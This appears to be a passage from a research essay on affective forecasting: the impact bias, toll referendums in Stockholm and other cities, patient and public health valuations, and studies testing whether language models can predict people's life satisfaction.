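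Another source of error is projection bias, which Coleman defines as exaggerating how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. An election study by Gilbert and colleagues, which only 25 voters completed, contains an example, although it concerns opinions instead of tastes. Before the 1994 election for governor of Texas, supporters of Ann Richards rated her opponent, George W. Bush, 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor. They expected to give him the same rating a month after a Bush victory, but by then it had risen to 3.60, before he had taken office. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the change to the psychological immune system, but the voters' mistake was to assume that their current opinion would last. Drivers who are angry about a proposed toll may make the same assumption.

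Recovery softens only bad events, which suggests that people should misjudge bad events more than good ones. Across the three field studies in *Immune Neglect*, the bias was substantial for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) and close to zero for good ones (0.02 to 0.12). Later studies found clear overestimates for good events too, including the football win, so the bias may be smaller for good events rather than absent. Residents could still overestimate how bad a dreaded toll will feel by more than they overestimate how good a welcome tram line will feel.

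### Is the bias in the question?

In 2012, Linda Levine, Heather Lench and two colleagues argued that much of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask about feelings. In the usual procedure, people imagine an event, such as being refused a permanent job, and predict how happy they will be "in general" a year later. After the event, researchers ask people how happy they are in general these days, without mentioning the event.

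Levine's group found that most forecasters misread the question about how they would feel in general. Having just imagined the event, they predicted how they would feel when thinking about it. Those predictions were bound to look exaggerated compared with later answers about life as a whole. When the researchers asked about feelings toward the event both times, forecasts were very accurate, with a slight tendency to underestimate. In the group's meta-analysis, people reliably overestimated their feelings only when they answered the general question some time after the event.

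Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection in 1998. They argued that people make a real mistake, not one created by the questionnaire, when they overlook how little they will think about an event later. If a resident expects the toll to spoil her mood next year because she wrongly pictures herself brooding over it, her forecast is still wrong. They also pointed out that the bias appears within minutes of an event, as in the job experiment, before anyone has had time to forget it. In a 2013 reply, *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, Wilson and Gilbert again argued that the bias is real. Levine's group answered that the bias was both dead and alive, like Schrödinger's cat.

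The first answer depends on what forecasters think the question means. Their error is real if they understand that it is about their general mood, but they may have made no error if they think it is about the event. To separate the two, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, asked unambiguous questions alongside the usual ambiguous one. They followed 643 students awaiting an exam grade and 706 Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. The table shows how much people overestimated the main emotion they expected, such as unhappiness for students whose grade was worse than they had hoped.

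| What people predicted and later reported | Exam grade | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings "in general" (the ambiguous question) | 2.02 | 1.62 |
| How often they felt that way about the event | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Effect on their overall mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| How strongly they felt about the event | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The exam study used a nine-point scale for all ratings, but the election study used eleven-point scales for frequency and mood, so the figures in that column are only roughly comparable.

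Levine's group was right that the usual question inflates the bias. That question produced the largest error in both studies, and people predicted the strength of their feelings about the election almost perfectly. But they still overestimated how often they would have those feelings and how much the outcome would affect their mood. For the election, the error about mood grew from 0.84 points in the first days to 1.76 three weeks later, as people got used to the result. Those who most overestimated how often they would think about the event also tended to overestimate how often they would feel emotional about it, as focalism predicts.

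The accurate forecasts of strength are also limited evidence. Researchers reminded people of the election before asking how strongly they felt about it, so people had it in mind both when predicting their feelings and when reporting them. The nurse might correctly predict how annoyed she will be whenever someone brings up the toll. But if hardly anyone brings it up, the council would learn little from her prediction about how she feels over the year.

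People can find it hard to predict even the strength of a feeling. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), 84 Chinese students offered another player a share of 100 yuan and received nothing if that player refused. They rated the same emotions on the same nine-point scale before the game and right after the answer. Students whose offer was accepted had predicted a happiness of 7.05 and reported 6.35, while those whose offer was refused had predicted an unhappiness of 6.29 and reported 5.78. Neither a change of question nor the passage of time can explain these errors, which supports the second answer that Gilbert and colleagues gave. But the errors are much smaller than those the ambiguous question produced in the exam study.

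Lench and colleagues left 313 people out of their main analysis of the election because those people thought either candidate's victory would be bad. A council will likewise have many residents who dislike both the toll and the traffic.

### Forecasts of ordinary days

Most people will experience a road toll as a small part of ordinary days, so forecasts of feelings on such days may be a better guide than forecasts of feelings after elections. Moeck and colleagues had 209 adults in eastern Australia rate their feelings from 0 to 100 on their phones, nine times a day for a week. Participants predicted their feelings for the whole week in advance, and for the next day each evening. They also rated how they had felt, each evening for that day and at the end of the week for the whole week. The table shows the average forecast minus the average feeling, measured both in the moment and looking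 back.

| Forecast | Compared with ratings in the moment | Compared with ratings looking back |
|---|---|---|
| Good feelings tomorrow | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Bad feelings tomorrow | +5.7 | −0.2 |
| Good feelings next week | +3.3 | −2.2 |
| Bad feelings next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

The two negative figures are small enough to be due to chance. The errors for single days are a few points on a 100-point scale, much smaller than the early studies suggest. The largest error is for bad feelings over a whole week, and it halves when people look back on the week instead of reporting as they go, possibly because forecasts and recollections both draw on memory. So the size of the experience gap also depends on whether the council chooses to use how people feel during the year or how they judge it afterwards, even if every forecast stays the same.

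Participants' forecasts predicted differences between people much better than differences between one person's days. When someone predicted that a day would be 10 points more pleasant than their own average, it was only about 2.6 points more pleasant. People whose forecasts were 10 points higher than other people's felt about 8.3 points better, though this may be partly because some people give high numbers to everything. If forecasts about policies behave like forecasts about days, residents' answers will identify who is discontented better than they identify which version of the toll a given resident would mind least. A predicted difference of 10 points between two versions might be only two or three points in real life.

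In a second study, 69 Stanford students and alumni were asked each morning to name the event they were least looking forward to that day and predict how it would make them feel. They reported back in the evening. On a five-point scale, they overestimated their bad feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their good ones by 0.15. The prediction and the report were both about the event, so the mismatch that Levine's group criticised can't explain the result. Some of the error may have come from wrong expectations about the event, because in 176 evening surveys people said it had not gone at all as they expected. Moeck and colleagues dropped only the 28 cases in which the event clearly hadn't happened.

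The direction of the error depended on what people were forecasting. They expected whole days to bring more good and bad emotion than they did, but expected unpleasant events to feel worse in every way than they did. In *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, Patel and Urry (2024) reviewed recent studies and found similar variety, with some reporting overestimates, some underestimates and some no significant error.

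Lench and colleagues trace some underestimates to details that people lack when they make the forecast, such as the smell of baking cookies. Similarly, someone who reads on a page about the toll that traffic noise will fall by a third can't hear the quieter street.

Buechel and colleagues (2017) proposed that people are most likely to overestimate how strongly they will feel about events they expect to be important, probable and close. A toll that starts in March fits that description much better than a pension reform that takes forty years. Even if the council knew exactly how far residents misjudge their feelings about tolls, it couldn't assume that their error about pensions would have the same size or direction.

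### Experiences that change the person

All these studies assume that a person could in principle predict the feeling correctly. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this is impossible for some of life's largest choices, because they lead to experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change their most basic preferences. Her main example is having a child.

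*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) sets out L. A. Paul's argument as follows. To choose well, a person imagines living each possible future, judges what it would be like, and picks the one with the highest expected value. Someone without children can't do this for parenthood, because she doesn't know what being a parent is like. Even if she did, she would value it by her present preferences, which might change once she became a parent. She therefore can't rank life with and without children by what each would be like for her.

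Mathony and Messerli tested whether people are worse at predicting how they will feel about transformative experiences than about others. They took the 84 studies in the 2012 meta-analysis by Levine's group, kept those in which people predicted their happiness, and separated transformative events, such as a serious disease, from others, such as a football game. The average size of the forecasting error, standardized to allow for the studies' different scales, was 0.706 for transformative experiences and 0.697 for the rest, a negligible difference. They conclude that forecasts of transformative experiences are wrong, but no more so than forecasts in general.

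The result is less certain than it looks because only four studies, with 926 participants, involved transformative experiences, compared with 44 studies of other events. Mathony and Messerli calculated the precision of their comparison from the number of participants, as though each had faced a separate event. But if one of the four events were unusually easy to predict, the average would shift a great deal. Four events are also too few to represent transformative experiences in general. The data also include studies with the ambiguous question about happiness "in general", so the wording may explain part of the error in both groups.

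Paul could also reply that the test measures happiness, which may not capture what she means by the value of an experience. Even an accurate prediction of happiness doesn't settle whether people should judge their futures by their present preferences or their later ones. Paul's argument is also about imagining an experience from the inside, and Mathony and Messerli acknowledge they can't rule out that people skipped this and based their forecasts on what they had heard about others.

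A language model acting as a simulated judge has never had a child, and what it can say about parenthood comes from what people have written. If people can use others' accounts to predict how a transformative experience will feel, a model might be able to as well. If they can only predict it by imagining the new life from the inside, Paul's argument implies that a childless person can't do it, and a faithful simulation of her would only reproduce her guess.

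Paul's own solution is for a person to ask whether she wants to find out what parenthood is like, instead of trying to predict it. People can answer that question in advance, and a simulation could try to predict their answers. A council would have trouble using those answers, because a resident's curiosity about a different life is a reason for her to choose that life, but a much weaker reason for the council to choose it for everyone.

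### What a perfect simulation would copy

How far people mispredict their feelings depends on the question. In the exam study, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100, students overestimated their general feelings by about 25 points, the effect on their mood by 7, and the strength of their feelings about the grade by less than 5. A perfect simulation of those students would have made all three errors with a simulation gap of zero.

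The analyst faces the same choice of wording. She can ask how annoyed the nurse will be each time she pays the toll, how much it will affect her mood next year, or how satisfied she will be with her life in general. People may answer the first question fairly accurately, but it leaves out how seldom the nurse will think about the toll. The last question comes closest to what the council may want to know, but it risks the largest error unless the nurse understands that it covers everything else in her life too.

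The analyst also can't correct the ratings by subtracting a standard amount from each one. Students who got a good grade were less happy than they had expected, and students who got a bad one were less unhappy. On a single scale from discontent to content, the first group's forecasts were too high and the second group's were too low. A faithful simulation would tend to be too optimistic for cyclists who look forward to the toll and too pessimistic for drivers who dread it, so it would exaggerate the difference in how the two groups will feel once they have lived with it.

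## How judgments change once people live with an outcome

Unlike break-ups, exam grades and job rejections, a road toll affects a whole city at once, usually after years of public argument. Pollsters in several cities have asked residents about a toll before it started and again once drivers were paying it, which comes close to measuring the experience gap for the decision the council faces. Health research offers another large set of comparisons, between healthy people's ratings of a written description of an illness and patients' ratings of their own state with that illness.

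Neither field measures J − E cleanly. Most toll polls ask whether people would vote for the toll, so they measure approval, which can rise even if nobody's daily life improves. Health ratings come closer to measuring how good people think a life is, but the people who rate an illness from a description are rarely the ones who get it.

### Stockholm before and after its trial

Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor ruled out road tolls before the 2002 election, but the national party then needed the Greens' support to govern, and the Greens wanted a full-scale trial. From January 2006, drivers paid one to two euros each time they entered or left the inner city on a weekday. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked how people would vote in a referendum on the charges. The table shows the share of decided respondents who would vote yes, and the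 result of the actual referendum.

| When | What was happening | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial decided but not yet running | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| September 2006 | Referendum, with the charges switched off again | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charges back, now permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | | 67% |
| 2011 | | 68% |

The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about 3 points higher than in the whole county, so the change in survey area explains little of the rise.

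A perfect simulation of Stockholm's residents in late 2005 would have shown 34% support. That figure would have been accurate for their opinion at the time but 19 points too low as a forecast for the following April. The size of the gap also depends on which surveys are compared. It is −10 points with the 2004 survey as J and April 2006 as E, and −34 points with 2005 as J and 2011 as E. J itself fell by 9 points between the 2004 and 2005 surveys, before anyone had paid anything.

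### Why opinion turned

Eliasson found that beliefs about the toll's effects changed too little to account for the change in votes, so the usual explanation, better information, is not enough. People had doubted that the toll would work, then saw traffic across the line fall by about 22% and congestion by 30% to 50%. But between 2006 and 2007, support rose by 12 points while beliefs about the toll's effects did not change. By 2011 those beliefs had fallen back to roughly their 2004 level, but support had not fallen back. Even among people who thought the toll had no effect on congestion, the share in favour more than tripled from its lowest point.

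Wrong forecasts probably explain some of the shift in attitudes. Beforehand, people expected packed trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, none of which happened. They also seem to have expected more disruption to their own lives than they noticed afterwards. The changes drivers reported in their own travel add up to a 5% to 10% fall in car trips across the line, but private trips actually fell by around 30%. Some drivers may have forgotten trips they used to make, and people who had changed jobs or moved house had no old routine to compare with. Still, people are unlikely to be bothered much by a sacrifice they can't remember making. Relief of this kind explains the softer attitude among drivers better than it explains the equally large shift among people without a car.

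Adaptation and a preference for whatever exists are hard to tell apart in these surveys. A driver who has adapted minds the toll less than she did at first, while a driver with a status quo bias may mind it just as much but oppose any change, so she resists both the toll's introduction and its later removal. Eliasson describes how loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, could produce the second pattern. Before the toll, drivers stand to lose money and gain time, but once it is in place, abolishing it would save them money and lose them time. The referendum offers a weak test of status quo bias. The charges were off when people voted, so support should have dropped if people simply favoured whatever was in force that day, and it didn't. But after seven months with a toll and only a few weeks without one, voters may well have thought of the toll as normal.

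News coverage changed even faster than opinion. Before the trial, 39% of newspaper articles about the charges were negative and 3% were positive. Once it was running, 22% were negative and 42% positive. Journalists may have changed readers' minds or followed them, or both may have reacted to the emptier streets. The referendum also gave the toll the democratic backing it had lacked, and a later agreement set aside its revenue for a new road, which showed motorists that the toll was not a campaign against them. Eliasson's favoured explanation, which covers much of this, is that few people have a settled view of congestion pricing, so they borrow one from a similar issue, such as taxes or the environment. As the argument cooled, people stopped judging the toll as a moral question and treated it more like a parking fee.

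The surveys also drew a new sample each time, which can distort the results within groups. Support among drivers who often paid the charge rose from 15% to 53%, but those who hated it most may have left this group by no longer driving into the centre. Support rose in every group, though, including people who never drove, so drivers changing groups can't be the main cause of the rise.

Asking people why they changed their minds would not have settled the matter. In 2006, 29% of all respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. In a 2007 survey, only 13% remembered becoming more positive in 2006, even though the yes vote had grown by 19% of the population. A council that runs a pilot should therefore record residents' opinions beforehand and not rely on residents to recall them.

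Behaviour was much easier to predict than opinion. A standard transport model, which assumes that people weigh travel time against money, forecast a 16% fall in traffic across the line, and the measured fall was 20%. The same assumptions could not account for the change in opinion. So even if a simulation correctly predicts how many drivers will switch to the bus, that is not enough reason to trust its prediction of how residents will judge the toll.

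### Gothenburg, Bergen and New York

Support for congestion charges in Gothenburg at first followed the same pattern as in Stockholm, as we would expect if familiarity were enough to change people's judgments. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that support in Gothenburg had fallen to 27% just before charging began in January 2013. In the referendum of September 2014, 55% voted to abolish the charges, so 45% wanted to keep them, 18 points more than in the earlier poll. Support rose about as much in Stockholm in the first months, but from a much higher start.

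A poll taken just after the referendum put support at 51%. Undecided people may have leaned against the charges when they had to vote, or supporters may have been more willing to answer a survey. Either way, of two measures of E taken within months of each other, only one showed majority support. By March 2016 support was declining again. The city had less congestion to relieve than Stockholm and more people who depended on cars, and the revenue went to a package dominated by a rail tunnel whose expected benefits were less than half its cost. The charges had also gone up in 2015, to raise money rather than reduce traffic, so people in 2016 were living with a somewhat different policy from the one they had judged in 2012.

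Both patterns appeared in Bergen, Norway, thirty years apart. When the city put a ring of toll booths around its centre in 1986, a newspaper poll found 13% in favour. Within a year, 50% were. In February 2016 the city replaced the flat toll with one that cost 80% more in the rush hour and 24% less outside it. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* reports five telephone surveys of about 600 people each, two before the change and three after. Queues shrank, saving drivers more than 7,000 hours a day, but the average opinion on a scale from 1 to 7 went from 3.85 to 3.78, a difference easily explained by chance.

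By 2016, people in Bergen had argued about tolls for decades, and many had probably made up their minds. There was also less opposition to reverse, since the average opinion before the change was already close to the neutral 4. Opinion improved most in the northern suburbs, where delays fell most, and worsened in the west, where drivers gained least. With so few respondents in each district, this could be chance, but better information or real benefits would produce this pattern, whereas a general preference for the status quo would not.

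New York City voters appear to have switched quickly from opposing the city's congestion toll to supporting it. In December 2024, Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2024) found that voters statewide opposed the planned $9 toll for central Manhattan by 51% to 29%. City voters opposed it by 56% to 32%, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Siena poll support for congestion pricing keeps rising* (2025). The toll started in January, and in March 42% of city voters wanted to keep it and 35% wanted it gone.

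But the question had changed between the two surveys, as the pollster explained to NY1. In December, the pollster asked voters whether they supported or opposed Governor Hochul's reinstated $9 plan. In March, the pollster first presented Hochul's view that the toll was working and should remain, and President Trump's view that it was an unfair tax and should go, then asked which should happen. Many New Yorkers who disliked the toll may have chosen to keep it because they disliked siding with Trump even more.

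Two other polls suggest how much this matters. Quinnipiac University (2025) found in March that city voters opposed the toll by 54% to 41%, but also disapproved of Trump's action to end it by 49% to 45%. The Partnership for New York City, a business group that backs the toll, published a February poll in which 27% of the state's voters supported it and 47% opposed it, almost the same as in December, yet 59% wanted Trump to let it continue. People can oppose a policy and still oppose scrapping it, especially when they distrust the person who would scrap it. Answers to "should it remain?" partly reflect that preference for leaving things alone, and nobody can ask that question before the toll exists.

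Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) found that the statewide share who wanted the congestion toll to remain rose from 33% in March to 39% in May, then slipped to 37% in June, when 44% wanted it eliminated. The June drop is smaller than the 4.4-point margin of error. City voters still leaned towards keeping the toll, while suburban voters wanted it gone by two to one. Acadia Center's *Congestion Pricing* later reported that 57% of city residents wanted the toll to continue, but this advocacy group attributes the figure only to "a recent poll", so it adds little. WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* describes an uproar that had largely faded by January 2026, which could mean that people had grown used to the toll or were tired of the subject.

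Faster journeys probably don't explain whatever real change in opinion there was. In slides from the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), the analyst Adam Schmidt reports that 8% to 14% fewer vehicles entered the zone, but average speeds on trips within it rose only from 8.45 miles an hour in 2024 to 8.50 in 2025.

These cities give the council some reason to expect opposition to soften after the toll starts, but no reliable figure to add to its own poll result. Approval rose by 19 points within months in Stockholm but didn't rise in Bergen in 2016, and nobody can say how much of the rise in New York came from the poll question.

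### Putting a number on an illness

Health agencies regularly face the council's problem. To compare a drug that relieves pain with one that prolongs life, they need a common unit, and most use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and someone has to decide how much less than 1 a year in worse health should count.

The first step is to describe a person's health. The EQ-5D, the questionnaire that agencies use most widely, covers five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, a patient rates each area on one of five levels, from no problems to extreme ones, which gives 5⁵, or 3,125, possible health states.

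The second step is a rating, often by a method called the time trade-off. An interviewer gives a member of the public one of these descriptions, perhaps moderate pain and some trouble walking, and asks her to imagine living that way for ten years and then dying. Would she rather have nine years in full health? If she says yes, the interviewer offers eight, then seven, until she can't choose. Suppose that happens at seven years. Then

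value of the state = 7 / 10 = 0.7

If a person values a health state at 0.7, ten years in it are worth 7 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to her. A treatment that raised the value from 0.7 to 0.9 for five years would add 0.2 × 5, or 1 QALY. If she would rather die at once than spend any time in a state, its value is below zero, and interviewers use a modified question to find out how far below. Researchers ask many people to value a sample of the states, then use a regression to estimate the values of the rest.

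The member of the public answers from a five-line description, much as a resident answers from a page about the toll, so her answer is J. To get something like E, researchers ask patients to make the same trade for their own current health.

### How far patients and the public disagree

*Whose Quality of Life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) gives two standard examples. The public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. A person who values it at 0.39 would give up about six of ten years to be rid of dialysis, compared with a little over four at 0.56. People without a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, valued life with one at 0.80, while people who had one valued it at 0.92. The experience gaps are −0.17 for dialysis and −0.12 for a colostomy.

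The choice of rater can matter even more in the worst states. Dolan's *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997) reports that the British public rated the worst possible state in the older, three-level version of the EQ-5D at −0.59, well below death, which is set at 0. When Burström and colleagues (2014) built Swedish values from people's ratings of their own health, the value for the same state was 0.34. Much of that difference has nothing to do with experience. The countries differ, the Swedish question did not allow answers below zero, and people confined to bed in extreme pain seldom fill in surveys, so the 0.34 is largely extrapolated from milder states.

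The public tends to make the opposite mistake about mental illness, underestimating how bad it is. *How Bad Is Depression?* (Pyne et al., 2009) found that people with depression judged depressed states to be worse than the general public did. The two sets of EQ-5D values are consistent with this. The British public thought extreme pain reduced the value of a life more than extreme anxiety or depression, but when Swedes rated their own health, anxiety and depression lowered the ratings more than any of the other four dimensions. One plausible reason is that a man who uses a wheelchair spends much of his day thinking about other things, while depression affects how people feel about whatever they are thinking about. Depression also weakens the ability to adapt that helps people with other illnesses.

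Some researchers doubt that the preferences of patients and the public differ much. A meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues (2006) found no significant difference. Another, by Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010), found that patients valued health states more highly, but that the difference depended on how people were asked, so the famous examples are a poor guide to the average illness.

### What lies behind the health gap

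Part of the gap may come from the five-line description. "Some problems in walking about" covers both a stiff knee and a walk that takes an hour instead of ten minutes. If healthy readers picture something worse than the typical patient has, the two groups are rating different states. The description also leaves out the patient's marriage, garden and job, which go on as before. A longer description could supply some of this missing information.

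Patients may also use the scale differently. *What Is Perfect Health to an 85-Year-Old?* (Ubel et al., 2005) found that people rated their own health lower when the top of the scale meant perfect health for a 20-year-old than when it meant simply "perfect health". An old patient who rates her health at 80 points may be comparing herself with other old people. The time trade-off uses years instead of points, but her answer still depends on what she considers full health, and a long illness may have lowered her standard.

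The answers also come from different people, since dialysis patients in a study are those who have survived, accepted treatment and felt well enough to take part. Media coverage, which was so important in Stockholm, is an unlikely cause here because researchers can question both groups in the same month.

The best evidence that healthy people mispredict life with an illness comes from recording people's moods during daily life instead of asking for general ratings. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people, and had them record their mood at intervals for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but the healthy participants had expected that life on dialysis would make them much unhappier than the patients were. This is another example of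 the impact bias, even though dialysis takes up several hours a day, several days a week.

Dialysis patients can be in a good mood and still think something is wrong. A value of 0.56 means they would give up more than four of every ten years to be rid of dialysis, while patients who were content in every sense would give up none. Patients' feelings during the day can differ from their judgements about their lives, as they can for the council's drivers, and the gap between patients and the public is bigger for feelings than for judgements.

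In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) compared people who had a colostomy with people whose colostomies had been reversed. Both groups knew the condition from experience, but the former patients gave it a lower value than the current ones. If experience simply supplied facts, the two groups should have agreed. The former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped, which would be a reason to trust the current patients. Or the current patients may have been making peace with something they couldn't change, which would be a reason to trust the former patients instead.

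Healthy people can also improve their forecasts without falling ill. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) found that people predicted a better life with a disability after considering how their feelings would change over time, but not after thinking about the parts of life the disability would leave untouched. The lack of effect from the latter exercise is surprising, because the football fans' forecasts became more moderate when they listed a day's other activities. To get residents to think about how their feelings towards the toll may change, the analyst could ask them to recall an earlier price rise and how they felt about it a year later.

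### Whose rating should count

The first argument for relying on people who live with an outcome is that they know more about it. A dialysis patient has had hundreds of sessions, while a healthy respondent has spent half a minute reading a five-line description. If they disagree about what that life is like, it seems perverse to believe the respondent, who is guessing. It also seems insulting to tell a contented person with a disability that her life is worth 0.39 of a healthy one because strangers dread living it.

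But people can become content by lowering their standards. Menzel, Dolan, Richardson and Olsen (2002) distinguished several kinds of adaptation that deserve different treatment. A patient who learns new skills or finds new pursuits has improved her life, and her rating should reflect that. Another patient may give the same rating because she has forgotten what full health was like or stopped hoping for much, even though she has lost more. A time trade-off can't tell these cases apart, and neither can a poll that asks drivers whether they are satisfied with a toll.

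High ratings can also disadvantage the people who give them. The table uses the dialysis figures to value one year of each kind of benefit.

| Whose rating | A year on dialysis | Gain from one more year of life on dialysis | Gain from a year in full health instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

An agency that used patients' ratings instead of the public's would pay more to keep dialysis patients alive and less to cure them. It would also tend to move money from physical disability to mental illness, which people who have experienced it rate as worse than the public does. So it isn't obvious which ratings favour patients as a group. A patient might reasonably want the agency to use her own rating when it considers prolonging her life and the public's when it considers funding a cure, but the agency would then be giving the same year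 on dialysis two different values.

Defenders of the public's rating also argue that in a tax-funded health system, healthy people are buying insurance against illnesses they don't yet have, and buyers normally decide which risks worry them most. But their forecasts of what those illnesses are like may be wrong, so the argument supports letting the public set priorities more strongly than letting it estimate how dialysis feels. An agency could ask respondents how to divide the budget after telling them how patients rate their own lives.

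It isn't clear who "lives with" the toll. NY1 pointed out that the Siena polls left out New Jersey drivers, who pay to enter Manhattan. Several municipalities around Stockholm held their own referendums, and adding their votes to the city's gave a majority against the charges. But that total is misleading, because only the municipalities with hostile majorities had organised a vote. People inside Stockholm's toll boundary paid more on average than those outside it and saved less time, so the city's approval can't be explained by residents making others pay.

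If approval after the fact justifies a policy, a government may impose almost anything that people will get used to. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to override voters because the voters will later change their minds, and he leaves the question open. Anyone arguing that it is sometimes ethical would need to show that people later approve because of things they learned, such as how little the toll disrupted their week, and that they would still approve if they could easily go back. Their approval would count for much less if it came from resignation or from a government deliberately shaping their preferences. Stockholm partly met that standard, because it switched the toll off and let residents choose while they had recent experience of life both with and without it.

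### What health agencies do

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) relies on patients to describe their health using the EQ-5D questionnaire, and on a sample of the public to value the health states they describe. Sweden's agency for subsidised medicines, TLV, prefers in its guidelines to use values from people who are in the health state themselves, so Burström and colleagues' ratings are of practical use there. The two agencies can therefore reach different conclusions about the same drug from the same trial and the same completed questionnaires.

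In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the research institute it created from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending treatments. Lawmakers were concerned that any value below 1 discounts the lives of people with disabilities. Using patients' own ratings would make that discount smaller for dialysis and larger for depression.

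## Comparing simulated well-being ratings with reports from people living those lives

A model might predict how residents will rate the toll after a year of paying it better than the residents themselves can, because it has learned from accounts by people who have lived through many kinds of change, including illness, divorce and unemployment. But it has also learned from what other people imagine those lives are like. One way to test how well a model judges what a life is like for the person living it is to have it predict how satisfied people are with their current lives and compare its predictions with their own ratings.

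### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries. They turned each respondent's answers into a profile of facts, such as age, income, health and employment, and attitudes, such as how much freedom the person felt they had. Four models then predicted the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 from the profile alone.

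The predictions of the two best language models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, differed from people's own ratings by 1.57 points on average, and those of the worst, Gemma 3, by 1.80. An ordinary linear regression using the same information was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to the real ratings of 80% of the sample before predicting the other 20%. The language models may also have lost a little accuracy because the survey's scale starts at 1, not 0.

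Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that Gemma's average error exceeded the regression's by about 0.4 points of life satisfaction, roughly the effect of losing a job or getting married. The comparison is a little misleading, since errors about individuals can cancel in an average. But they cancel only if they run in both directions, and the models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, smallest for ratings of 6 to 8, and larger again near 10. The regression showed a weaker version of this pattern, as any method that mostly predicts middling ratings will show it to some degree.

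The models also misjudged what makes people satisfied. All four overstated how much unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction, and understated the effects of income and of feeling free. Three of the four overstated the effect of education. The errors about unemployment and health resemble the mistake of outsiders, such as the healthy people who expected dialysis to make them much unhappier than dialysis patients were. Imitating outsiders would less easily explain why the models underrated freedom. The models also cannot simply have given too much weight to everything in the profiles, because the profiles included income and freedom, whose effects they understated.

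Differences between countries almost disappeared in the models' predictions. After adjusting for individual circumstances, reported satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while predicted satisfaction mostly stayed within half a point of that level. This happened even though each profile named the person's country. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models didn't predict this. Income also matters more for satisfaction in poorer countries, but the models gave it nearly the same effect everywhere.

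The researchers then told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions. This moved its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe closer to the real figures, but also changed its predictions for countries outside the region. If the analyst adds a sentence about Stockholm's experience to her prompt, she should check what else it changes.

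The published version of *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025) advises against substituting models for people's own reports of well-being.

### Singing mushrooms and road tolls

To find out where such errors come from, Pataranutaporn and colleagues invented facts about people that could not have been in any model's training data. One of the four sets runs from a person who drives a laughing car to a person who has adopted a family of singing mushrooms. The wording changes gradually through five facts in between, including a bicycle that tells funny stories and garden tools that hum tunes.

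Another model wrote fake research papers claiming that laughing cars raise life satisfaction and singing mushrooms lower it. The researchers put these papers in the prompt, added one of the seven facts to a real person's profile, and had the models predict that person's satisfaction. The papers covered only the two facts at the ends of the range, so a model that learned just their claims would have treated the five facts in between alike.

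Predictions from GPT, Gemma and Llama fell gradually from the laughing car to the mushrooms. When the researchers swapped the claims, the trend reversed, and fake papers about unrelated inventions produced no trend. Claude's predictions tended in the same direction, but they didn't differ significantly from those it made without the papers.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similar wording instead of understanding. Their experiment supports the claim about wording better than the claim about understanding. Someone who knew only that laughing cars make people happy might reasonably guess that funny bicycles do too, and there is no true answer to compare the guess with. The researchers didn't give the task to people, who might have answered the same way.

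For a new policy, this suggests that a model's prediction will be based on texts about things that sound similar, which for the toll might be taxes, fines and parking fees. Residents may judge the toll in much the same way before it starts, if Eliasson is right that people base their views of congestion charges on their views of similar issues. Relying on these texts could therefore make the model more accurate about residents' opinions before the toll starts but less accurate about their opinions a year later, when they have experienced the toll itself.

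### Newer models and the spread of satisfaction

In September 2026, one of the same researchers repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The resulting paper, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026), found that the models reproduced the link between income and average satisfaction fairly well. Each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with 0.22 points more satisfaction among real people and 0.24 to 0.28 points more in the predictions. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that models understate the effect of income, because that comparison held health, employment and other circumstances constant.

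The models were much worse at reproducing how much satisfaction varies among people with similar incomes. The standard deviation within an income group averaged 2.17 points among real people, but only 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the other four models in between. The models understated the spread by 24% to 60%. As with opinion surveys, the format contributed to this, since the prompt asked for the one rating the person would most likely give. Linear regression also understated the spread.

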